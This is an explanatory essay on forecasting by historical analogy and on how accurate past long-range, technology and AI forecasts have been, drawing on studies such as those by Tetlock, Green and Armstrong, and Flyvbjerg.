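Most forecasters compare a new case with an old one and expect a similar result. Experiments and case studies show that people often choose the old case for poor reasons. They forecast better when they compare several real cases by a fixed procedure, and best when they have dozens of similar cases, as planners of railways and bridges do. New technologies seldom have that many precedents, so a forecast about them can depend heavily on which precedents the forecaster picks.

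### What an analogy has to get right

A forecast by analogy makes four claims:

1. A past case had certain features.
2. It ended in a certain way.
3. Those features helped to bring about that ending.
4. The new case has the same features, so it will probably end the same way.

People often leave the third claim unstated, although the conclusion depends on it. In *Story Similarity in Arguments from Analogy*, Walton supports the claim that two cases are similar by matching them as stories, in which one event leads to the next in a familiar way. This is stricter than listing shared features. Two wars may both begin with a surprise attack in winter, but that is little help in predicting who will win the second one.

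An analogy can also fail because the past case might have ended differently. Suppose the Cuban missile crisis had a 60% chance of ending peacefully. A new crisis exactly like it would then have a 40% chance of ending in violence, even though the only precedent ended in peace. If hindsight doubles the perceived odds of peace, as it did on average in Fischhoff's experiments, a forecaster will put the chance of peace at 75%.

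People may also pick an analogy because it suits a conclusion they have already reached. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Americans who wanted to fight compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, while opponents compared the Persian Gulf with Vietnam. The ground war lasted 100 hours, so Vietnam was a poor guide to how long the fighting would take, but that doesn't show that Saddam resembled Hitler.

### Munich, Korea and Vietnam

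In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich published an experiment on how easily an analogy can influence people. Students of international conflict read about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy, and recommended what the United States should do. One version hinted at the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars, a president from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt, and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Another hinted at the Vietnam War, with refugees fleeing in small boats, a president from Texas, like Lyndon Johnson, and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after Johnson's secretary of state.

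In an experiment, students who read about a fictional crisis recommended more forceful intervention if their version contained hints of the Second World War, such as the name of a hall. These hints should have made no difference, because they had no bearing on whether an intervention would succeed. However, officials with weeks to study a real crisis might be harder to influence.

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examines how historical analogies shaped the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Khong found that the Korean War was the most influential analogy. American troops had saved South Korea in 1950, which suggested that they could also save South Vietnam. But China had entered the Korean War when American troops advanced towards its border, which suggested that the United States should escalate gradually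 in Vietnam. Khong argues that this explains why President Johnson's advisers chose limited intervention over both withdrawal and an all-out attack on the North.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that the Korean and Vietnam wars were different. South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, and the United Nations had approved its defence. South Vietnam had a succession of weak governments and faced a guerrilla war. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better precedent. The differences he cited plausibly affect whether an intervention succeeds, but he did not persuade his colleagues.

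People also drew opposite lessons from Korea. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* describes how Matthew Ridgway, who had commanded American forces there, cited the war as a reason to stay out of Vietnam. The article adds that politicians often choose a lesson to sell a policy they already support. Khong answers such doubts by pointing out that officials used the Korean analogy in private as well as in public, and that it fits the details of what they chose. This is good evidence that the analogy influenced them, though people can also rationalise in private.

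A single success or failure that follows a historical analogy is weak evidence about the analogy's quality. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along its eastern border, because defenders had held the advantage in the First World War. That was accurate history, but it led to a bad forecast because tanks and aircraft had changed how armies fought by 1940. Mistaken history can also have good effects. President Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* shortly before the Cuban missile crisis. According to E-International Relations, its account of leaders blundering into war in 1914 is mistaken, but it may have made him more cautious.

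### Testing analogies on disguised conflicts

A better test gives many forecasters the same cases and scores their answers. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, did this with eight real conflicts that were either obscure or disguised. These included a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover of a telephone company, and a dispute between countries preparing for war. Participants read a description of each conflict and chose from a list of three to six possible decisions.

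Green and Armstrong surveyed academics, students and practitioners, who expected experts to be right 45% of the time. Experts using unaided judgement were right only 32% of the time, compared with 29% for students and 28% for random guesses. Experts with at least five years' experience of managing conflicts did slightly worse than those with less. High-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and low-confidence ones 41%, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

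In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) then tested a more disciplined method on the same number of conflicts. Each expert listed as many similar past cases as possible, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the available options. An administrator derived the forecast from these answers, so the expert could not explain away a precedent that didn't fit when the forecast was made. The table compares the results.

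| Source of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 28% |
| Students | 29% |
| Experts, unaided | 32% |
| Experts, structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts who thought of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Structured analogies cut the share of wrong forecasts by about a fifth, from 68% to 54%. The 60% figure is harder to interpret because experts were not randomly assigned to that group. Those who could recall several similar conflicts, including one they had taken part in, may have known more about conflicts of that kind.

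The experiment also covered only eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 73% of the time about the nurses' strike but only 10% about a protest by artists, so a different set of conflicts could have produced quite different averages. The method probably helps, but the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much.

Green and Armstrong also asked some students to imagine 100 similar situations and say how many would end in each way. These students were right 33% of the time, as often as students who picked the most likely decision directly. Imagining similar cases gives a forecaster no information about how real ones ended.

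People can choose and describe cases to suit a conclusion even when they follow a fixed procedure. Green and Armstrong later used structured analogies to forecast the outcome of concern about global warming, which they regarded as a false alarm. They compiled 26 earlier alarms and coded whether each had been accurate. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, checked the two he knew about. For one of these, radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, Green and Armstrong had coded the warnings as wrong in direction, as though radon prevented cancer. It is usually estimated to cause several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States.

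A reader of Gelman's post noticed that Green and Armstrong had coded none of the 26 alarms as accurate. With that coding, any rule for combining the cases would have predicted another false alarm. Gelman also doubted that local risks such as radon and power lines were comparable with global climate change. He still found the general approach appealing. The fault seems to lie in the choice and coding of cases, but a forecaster who wants a particular answer can influence both.

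### Why many cases are better than one

Suppose 30% of projects of a certain kind succeed. A forecaster who copies the outcome of one randomly chosen past project will be right 58% of the time, because both projects fail 49% of the time (0.7²) and both succeed 9% of the time (0.3²). A forecaster who follows the majority of five past projects will be right about 63% of the time, and with 25 projects this rises to 69%. Nobody can do better than 70% without knowing more about the new project. The success rate in a single past case can also only be 0% or 100%, while 25 cases give a usable estimate of the probability.

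Comparing cases also helps people see which features matter. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) note that people who study one case at a time tend to remember its surface details, and later recall it when they see a case that looks similar. People mention paper and tobacco when asked about cigarettes, but when they compare cigarettes with time bombs, they mention that both do their damage after a delay. In Gilovich's experiment, a second comparison might have led students to think about the strength of the two armies instead of the boxcars.

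The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed a method called reference class forecasting, drawing on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Planners collect similar finished projects, work out how far each one exceeded its budget, and add an allowance based on those overruns to the new estimate. In Flyvbjerg's data, about nine in ten large transport projects had cost more than planned, and rail projects had exceeded their budgets by 45% on average.

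One of the first applications of reference class forecasting, in 2004, concerned a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a basic cost estimate of £255 million. Its promoters had added a contingency that brought the total to £320 million. In a reference class of 46 earlier rail projects, half had overrun by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%. The line therefore needed £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

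Edinburgh never built that line as planned. The tram route that opened in 2014 covers some of the same ground. It cost £776 million, 42% more than the £545 million the city had budgeted for a longer route, and that overrun was close to the middle of the reference class. One project isn't enough to validate the method, but Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke reported in 2016 that reference class forecasting predicted the cost and duration of real projects more accurately than the usual alternatives.

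Railway budgets are unusually well suited to forecasting from past cases. Planners can compare many finished projects with recorded costs, and one city's overrun has little effect on another's. Countries that industrialised in the nineteenth century are less independent, because they copied Britain and one another. Ten of them therefore provide less evidence than ten independent cases would.

### The reference-class problem

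Every new case belongs to many classes, which can have different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Suppose that in 2021 a company was about to begin human trials of a CAR-T therapy for lung tumours. In CAR-T therapy, doctors take immune cells from a patient, alter them to attack a cancer and return them to the body. A forecast of whether regulators would eventually approve the treatment could depend on whether the forecaster used the approval rate for CAR-T therapies or the rate for lung cancer treatments.

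The industry group BIO analysed the results of drug trials from 2011 to 2020. Cancer drugs entering their first human trials had about a 5% chance of approval, while CAR-T therapies had about a 17% chance. An investor assessing a CAR-T cancer therapy could reasonably have used either figure, but one who used the second would have thought the therapy more than three times as likely to succeed.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. CAR-T therapies are a narrower class than cancer drugs, but by the end of 2020 regulators had approved them only for blood cancers, not for solid tumours, which are harder for the altered cells to enter. The narrowest class, CAR-T therapies for solid tumours, therefore had a success rate of zero, but it was young and most of its trials had not finished.

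A forecaster can't choose a class from statistics alone, because judging which features affect success requires knowledge of the biology. Here, the difficulty of reaching solid tumours is a good reason to estimate a probability well below 17%. Calculating the probability for several classes is also sensible. If the results are about the same, the choice of class hardly matters, but if they range from zero to 17%, the forecaster should not present any one of them as the base rate.

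### Railways and the space programme

In 1962 NASA gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences a grant to study how space exploration would affect American life in the long run. According to the Academy's *Space Exploration and Society*, the project was to look for unintended as well as intended consequences. Its first book, *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), edited by the historian Bruce Mazlish, used the nineteenth-century railway as a guide. Like the space program, the railway was expensive, relied on government support, needed new methods of management and excited the public.

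The contributors took the analogy more seriously than most people who use one, with specialists writing separate chapters on the railway's effects on the economy, business management, politics and the American imagination. Mazlish drew only cautious generalisations, for instance that no such invention determines economic growth by itself, and that each one helps some places and harms others. These generalisations are sensible, but too broad to score as forecasts.

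Robert Fogel, whose calculations had cast doubt on the importance of railways to American growth, wrote one of the chapters. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* describes how he even doubted that the American iron industry had depended on railway orders before the Civil War. Fogel developed the comparison between railways and space exploration in *Railroads as an analogy to the space effort* (1966). If the railways had not been indispensable to growth, their history was a poor reason to expect that rockets would be.

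Spaceflight did not follow the railway pattern. The United States had about 30,000 miles of track thirty years after its first lines opened in 1830, but fewer than 300 people had been to space thirty years after Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961. NASA's share of federal spending peaked in 1966, the year after the book appeared, and had fallen by more than three-quarters by 1975. No one has landed on the Moon since 1972, and an essay in NASA's history volume *Remembering the Space Age* (2008) calls the landings "a dead end".

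In the 1980s the American government tried again to make spaceflight resemble a transport business. Another chapter of *Remembering the Space Age* recounts how Ronald Reagan's administration opened the Space Shuttle to commercial customers, promising "routine, cost-effective access to space". After the *Challenger* accident of 1986, many of the Shuttle's conservative supporters turned against it. Planners in the early 1970s had expected dozens of flights a year, but the Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years.

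The most important difference was probably the destination. Railways connected towns and farms that already had passengers and goods to send, and in the West they opened land where people could settle, whereas the Moon had no inhabitants and produced nothing that anyone on Earth wanted to buy. Space became commercially valuable mainly through satellites for communication, navigation and weather forecasting, which move information rather than people or freight. The telegraph might have been a better analogy for satellites, but few people could have known in 1965 that they would be the part of the programme that mattered most.

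Part of the analogy may still hold. Reusable rockets have greatly reduced the cost of reaching orbit since the 2010s, and cheaper transport can create traffic that nobody foresaw. NASA (2015) returned to the transcontinental railway in a study that also covered the aerospace industry and the use and abuse of historical analogies. The original project is best remembered for the idea of social indicators, regular statistics on matters such as health, education and poverty, which its leaders developed while looking for ways to measure the effects of spaceflight.

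### Nuclear weapons as an analogy for AI

Nuclear weapons are among the most common analogies for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. These researchers compare the two because both grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could cause harm on a global scale. They also acknowledge large differences: AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and governments have not reached the kind of agreement about its dangers that they reached about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

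Hatz argues that the analogy is useful despite these differences. Scholars can borrow concepts such as deterrence from it, learn from policies that failed, and use it to make ambitious proposals respectable. In 1946, for example, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan was never adopted, but it shows that powerful people once seriously considered such an arrangement. These uses of the analogy do not depend on AI developing as nuclear weapons did.

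But warnings from history do involve a forecast. In one of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have preserved American dominance, and infer that rivals will reject similar plans for AI. But in 1945 Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he might have rejected a fairer plan too. Because there was only one Baruch Plan, historians can't easily separate the effect of its terms from that of Soviet suspicion. Hatz notes that some of the scholars she reviews raise this problem.

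Analogies are more convincing when researchers can find the same cause in the new case. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, notes that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. He infers that rivals would stay close behind a leading AI project, leaving it little time to work on safety at the end. Researchers can check this without relying on the 1940s by looking at how quickly AI companies' methods reach competitors through staff who change jobs, published papers and theft.

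The same approach helps with proposals to control the advanced chips used to train AI, as governments control uranium and plutonium. Chips and nuclear materials are both physical goods from a small number of suppliers. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and once someone releases a trained model, anyone can copy it. Controls on chips may therefore slow the training of new models without stopping the spread of those already released. The idea for the policy came from nuclear controls, but the forecast of how well it would work is based mostly on facts about chips and software.

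Hatz included only works that drew recommendations from nuclear history. That was a reasonable way to map this literature, but it leaves out researchers who looked at the analogy and found nothing worth recommending. The review therefore describes how scholars use the analogy but can't show how often it leads to good predictions. It is also too early to judge most of the predictions.

### Electricity and the Industrial Revolution

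Economists more often compare AI with electricity, usually to argue that its benefits will take a long time to appear. Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about another twenty years to reach half. Factory owners had arranged their machines around shafts driven by a central steam engine. To get the full benefit of electricity, they had to redesign their buildings, and many waited until the old equipment wore out.

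This analogy depends on whether companies face a similar delay with AI. They don't have to rebuild a factory to use software, so AI should spread faster. But they may still have to change how they divide up work, train staff and check results, which could take years. The analogy will fail if AI systems can eventually do most of that reorganising themselves.

The Industrial Revolution supports both hopes and fears. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages then grew much faster. Someone who expects AI to hold down wages can cite the first period, and someone who expects workers to share the gains can cite the second. Britain also fought a long war with France and taxed imported grain during the first period, and its population grew rapidly, so it is hard to say how much of the delay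 came from machines. (The growth rates of past economic revolutions raise separate questions.)

Forecasters can use several precedents instead of relying on one. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for how it spreads. He also lists seven historical events that came closest to a complete break with the past, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed all of them.

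That conclusion depends on whose society one considers. The list includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the continents after 1492. War and disease destroyed the Aztec and Inca states and may have killed nine in ten of the native people of the Americas. Makrehchi mentions the enormous changes in population but still counts the exchange as an event that states and markets absorbed. A historian who judged it from the Aztec side would count it as a break.

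Even if all seven cases were reassuring, they would support only a weak forecast. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/9 (11%) chance that the eighth such event would be different, and a chance as high as 35% would still be consistent with seven reassuring cases. Makrehchi himself allows for extreme outcomes and recommends planning for them.

### AI forecasters that follow old patterns

AI systems can also rely too heavily on precedent. The main example in *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, a 2026 post by FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems, concerns European Union sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. The EU had amended the sanctions in February, April, July and September 2025. Two runs of a forecasting agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 each gave a 95% chance of another amendment between 15 October and the end of the year, but the next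 one did not come until March 2026.

The September amendment was a complete overhaul, timed for a legal deadline in mid-October. Once the EU finished it, the main reason for frequent amendments was gone. The agent noted the deadline and that the overhaul might reduce the need for further action, but in its final reasoning it dismissed a pause of several months because that would contradict the established pattern.

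FutureSearch found the same error in a forecast of New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent gave only a 25% chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote, because no mayoral election had reached that number since 2001, but more than two million did. Most of those earlier elections had not been close, whereas in 2025 an independent candidate was appealing to voters excluded from the party primaries.

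These examples don't show that AI forecasters should generally pay less attention to the past. FutureSearch found them by looking through bad forecasts, and reports only an impression that this error is more common than its opposite. In the simulated Freeciv games, language models did worse than a simple base rate from other games, so they might have done better by following precedent more closely. The cases differ because Freeciv's rules stayed the same from one game to the next, while the EU's run of amendments had been leading up to a deadline that was about to pass.

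## The accuracy of long-range and technology forecasts

The most direct way to test whether people can forecast from the past is to check old forecasts against what happened. In the best long-range study, forecasters beat simple rules at predicting slow political changes up to 25 years ahead, though subject experts had an advantage in only one of two fields. In most assessments, fewer than half of technology forecasts were right, but those about computers and communications were much more accurate. Since 2021, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and in 2026 even some who extrapolated from recent trends predicted too little progress.

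### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is a squared error, like the scores in the simulated Freeciv games. But nobody knows the true probability of a real event, so researchers compare the forecast with 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- 90% for an event that happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
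- 90% for an event that does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

A forecaster's score is the average over many events, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A score means little until we compare it with that of a simple rule. Suppose 10 of 100 countries change their borders in some period. A no-change forecast, which gives every country a probability of zero, scores 1 on those ten countries and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.10. Giving every country the base rate of 10% scores 0.09. An expert who scores 0.12 on the same countries has done worse than both rules, which require no knowledge of any particular country, though better than the 0.25 from giving every country a 50% chance.

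The base-rate forecast in this example is also perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the countries given a 10% chance did change. But it gives Yugoslavia and Iceland the same probability. A useful forecaster must be well calibrated and must also give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't.

### Why old predictions are hard to grade

Most old predictions give no probabilities, and their wording is often too vague to score fairly. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

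The event being forecast may be just as vague. Tetlock recommends a clairvoyance test, in which someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. The question "Will India become a nuclear power?" fails this test because India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not declare itself a nuclear weapons state until its tests of 1998.

Successful predictions are also more likely to survive. If 1,000 commentators each make five predictions with a 50% chance of success, about 31 of them will get all five right by luck. Publishers will reprint those 31, and hardly anyone will look up the rest. Graders can avoid this bias by scoring a complete list of predictions compiled before the outcomes were known, but few such lists exist. Hindsight bias can also make a bold prediction look obvious to graders who know how things turned out.

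### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues avoided most of these problems by grading probability forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, and that could not be fully graded until 2022. Participants estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

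Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing variables to give forecasters a fair chance. They wanted questions that were easier than naming the American president 25 years ahead, but harder than judging whether North Korea or Iceland was likelier to build a bomb. They therefore looked for questions on which between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years. Of the nuclear questions, 12% resolved as changes, as did 23% of the border questions. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The borders of Sudan, Serbia and Ukraine were among those that changed.

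The study counted participants as experts if the subject was a large part of their professional work. The table gives average Brier scores over all three horizons. It also gives the score that results from assigning the overall base rate to every question.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Base rate for every question | about 0.08 | 0.13 |

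Experts and non-experts both did better than the base rate, even though that rate was calculated from the actual outcomes, which no one could have known in advance. On nuclear weapons, the experts were clearly better than the non-experts. When they gave a country a chance above 50% of acquiring the weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they had not simply predicted proliferation everywhere. On borders, expertise made no measurable difference.

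A plausible reason is that a bomb takes years of work on reactors or centrifuges, so specialists in 1988 already knew which governments had started. A border, by contrast, can change after a sudden war or the collapse of a government, and the history of a dispute may not reveal when that will happen.

Forecasts about both nuclear weapons and borders became less accurate the further ahead they looked. With each additional year, the average Brier score rose by about 0.002 for nuclear weapons and 0.005 for borders, which adds 0.04 and 0.10 over the 20 years between the shortest and longest horizons. The 25-year border forecasts were still more accurate than a no-change forecast, scoring about 0.15 compared with 0.225. At five years, a no-change forecast was hard to beat on nuclear weapons because only one answer in 42 was a change.

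Participants also tended to raise their probabilities too little for longer periods. A constant risk that amounts to 10% over five years amounts to 41% over 25, but most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more gave a 25-year forecast below what a constant risk would imply. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years, probably because individual errors were largest there and partly cancelled out.

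Sceptics can fairly object that only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, that participants spent about a minute on each country, and that the experts' advantage on nuclear weapons depends on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they selected questions that forecasters had some hope of answering. Their results refute the claim that nobody can forecast world politics 25 years ahead, but they do not show how much of it can be forecast.

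### The same forecasts in other histories

A track record covers only the history that happened, so luck may explain part of it. Tetlock and colleagues tested this by rescoring the forecasts as if some near misses had gone the other way. When they counted Iran as a nuclear power, the experts' advantage grew slightly. When they supposed that Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had broken away, experts and non-experts still scored about the same on borders.

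Forecasts of nuclear war gave a different result. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the others put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better over the periods that have ended, with 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). If one had happened by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73, and would now be criticised as complacent.

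Like the 81 years without nuclear war, the peaceful outcome is weak evidence of who was right. The experts gave 25 years of peace an 89% chance, and the others gave it 82%. A reader who found the two views equally credible in 1997 should have favoured the experts by only 52 to 48 in 2022. Even a long and excellent record of forecasting rare catastrophes can give us little reason to trust the next forecast.

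Tetlock and colleagues suggest scoring such questions with a logarithmic rule. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores 2.3 and one who gave it 1% scores 4.6, which is twice as bad. Their Brier scores would be 0.81 and 0.98, which hardly distinguishes the two forecasts.

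### Gradings of technology forecasts

The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had turned to forecasting. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that later evaluated some of the book's forecasts, describes it as the product of five years' work at Kahn's Hudson Institute. The book lists 100 technical innovations as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". They include home computers, pocket telephones, undersea colonies and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

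Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight reviewers to judge the list of forecast innovations. They found that fewer than half had arrived by the end of the century. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities, but "very likely" must mean something like 80%. If 45 of the 100 came true, giving all 100 an 80% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Much of the book's error was therefore overconfidence. The same list would have been well calibrated on average if each item had been given a 45% chance.

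The economist John Kay similarly concluded in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who had projected the historical pace of change forward from 1966 would have expected far more progress than occurred in materials, transport, drugs and daily life. They would have underestimated progress only in electronics. Engineers could have built some of the missing innovations, such as automated grocery stores, but people did not want them. Technology forecasters therefore have to predict demand as well as what engineers can build.

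Older forecasts did about as badly. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what followed, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise helped little at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all. People were worse at predicting the effects of a technology than the technology itself. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so forecasters would not have done better by predicting less change.

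Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached a more favourable verdict in 2018, when they graded forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. Like Albright, they found that accuracy differed greatly between fields. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were more accurate than those about physical effects, such as the power of weapons.

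The difference in subject matter probably explains much of the gap between their result and Albright's. A weapon can spend 20 years in development, so a military analyst in the 1990s could inspect early versions of much of the equipment armies would use in 2020. Kahn and Wiener covered everything from medicine to housing, and many of the innovations they forecast had no programme or budget.

### Opposed readings of the futurists

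In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked whether past futurists' record was so poor that long-range forecasting is hopeless. He commissioned Arb Research to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. About half of Asimov's and Clarke's gradable predictions had come true, and a smaller share of Heinlein's. Karnofsky concluded that their record seemed "fine".

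Dan Luu, a software engineer, disagreed in an essay published the same year. He graded a different group, well-known futurists including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Michio Kaku, and found that most were right no more than about 10% of the time. Luu also thought the grades behind Karnofsky's verdict were too generous. The people with good records in his essay mostly knew one subject in depth and made modest claims about it.

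They disagree partly because they graded different people, but the standard of grading may matter even more. Kurzweil judged that 86% of his own predictions for 2009 were correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated an overlapping list and counted a little over 40% as true or mostly true. Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy below 10%, though for a somewhat different set of predictions. A grader who accepts that something like the predicted device existed somewhere in the world will be far more lenient than one who requires people to be using it as the author described.

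Karnofsky and Luu were also asking different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range forecasting is hopeless, and a 50% success rate on surprising predictions made decades ahead is enough to show that it isn't. Luu was closer to asking whether a futurist's next prediction is worth acting on, and for that 50% is too low. To judge how skilled a futurist is, we also need to know what a simple rule would have scored on the same predictions, because some predictions, such as that people will still use roads in 50 years, take no skill to get right.

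Albright, Kay, and Kott and Perconti all single out information technology. Their agreement is more informative than any overall success rate because it does not depend on how strict each grader was. However, it rests on a single period, when the cost of computing kept falling.

### AI forecasts that have come due

Early forecasts of AI were too optimistic. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best system to solve about 13% of them by June 2022, but it solved 50%.

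The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. One question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a difficult contest for school pupils. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, with a median date of 2035. The experts gave an 8.6% chance, with a median date of 2030. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

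On that question the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both close to the worst possible. A single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. But when the institute graded the tournament's early results in 2025, it found the same error on three other AI tests. Across all four tests, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

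All four failures involved the same improvement in language models, so they were not independent. The participants were not generally pessimistic about technology, since they expected cheaper hydrogen from renewable power and far more machinery for capturing carbon dioxide from the air than the world had by 2024. They thus overestimated progress in heavy equipment and underestimated it in computing, as Kay's imaginary forecaster of 1966 would have done. Across all the questions graded so far, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

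Few AI forecasts with stated probabilities have come due since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts of transformative AI have not yet resolved, and the forecasters' records in predicting AI results on mathematics tests are at best indirect evidence of how accurate those forecasts will be.

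### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast from the past is to extend a trend, and this sometimes works for decades. In 1971 Intel sold a chip with 2,300 transistors, and Gordon Moore later predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Twenty doublings from 1971 give 2.4 billion transistors by 2011, when Intel's largest processor had 2.6 billion.

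Airliner speeds, by contrast, stopped rising. Cruising speed roughly tripled between the mid-1930s and the late 1950s, to about 900 kilometres an hour, and another tripling would have brought it to 2,700 by about 1980. Concorde came fairly close, but it burned too much fuel and made too much noise to replace ordinary jets. Airlines retired it in 2003, and today's airliners fly about as fast as those of the late 1950s. Moore's prediction is famous because the trend lasted, so it is a poor guide to how long trends usually last.

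Past data can also fit more than one trend. Suppose a measure stands at 100, 110 and 121 in three successive years. A straight line from the first point to the last misses the middle one by only half a point, and a curve that grows by 10% a year fits all three exactly. Ten years after the first measurement, the line reaches 205 and the curve 259. After 20 years, they reach 310 and 673. If the data were at all noisy, a forecaster could not tell from the first three years which of the two the measure was following.

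*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested eight curves of AI progress in a way that avoids some hindsight. It fitted the curves to the data available at each of a series of earlier dates, then measured how well each curve predicted later results. A pair of straight lines did best on three of four measures. One line covered ordinary models, and the other, two to three times as steep, covered reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and work through a problem in writing before they answer.

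Someone who had extended a single line from 2023 would therefore have underestimated progress. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the test cannot show how fast progress will be in a few years. On the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best. The measures on which progress sped up mostly involve programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results.

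A forecast by Ajeya Cotra shows how quickly even a recent trend can become outdated. Cotra works at METR, which measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a human expert would need. At the start of 2026 the best model managed about five hours. That figure had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied just under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40.

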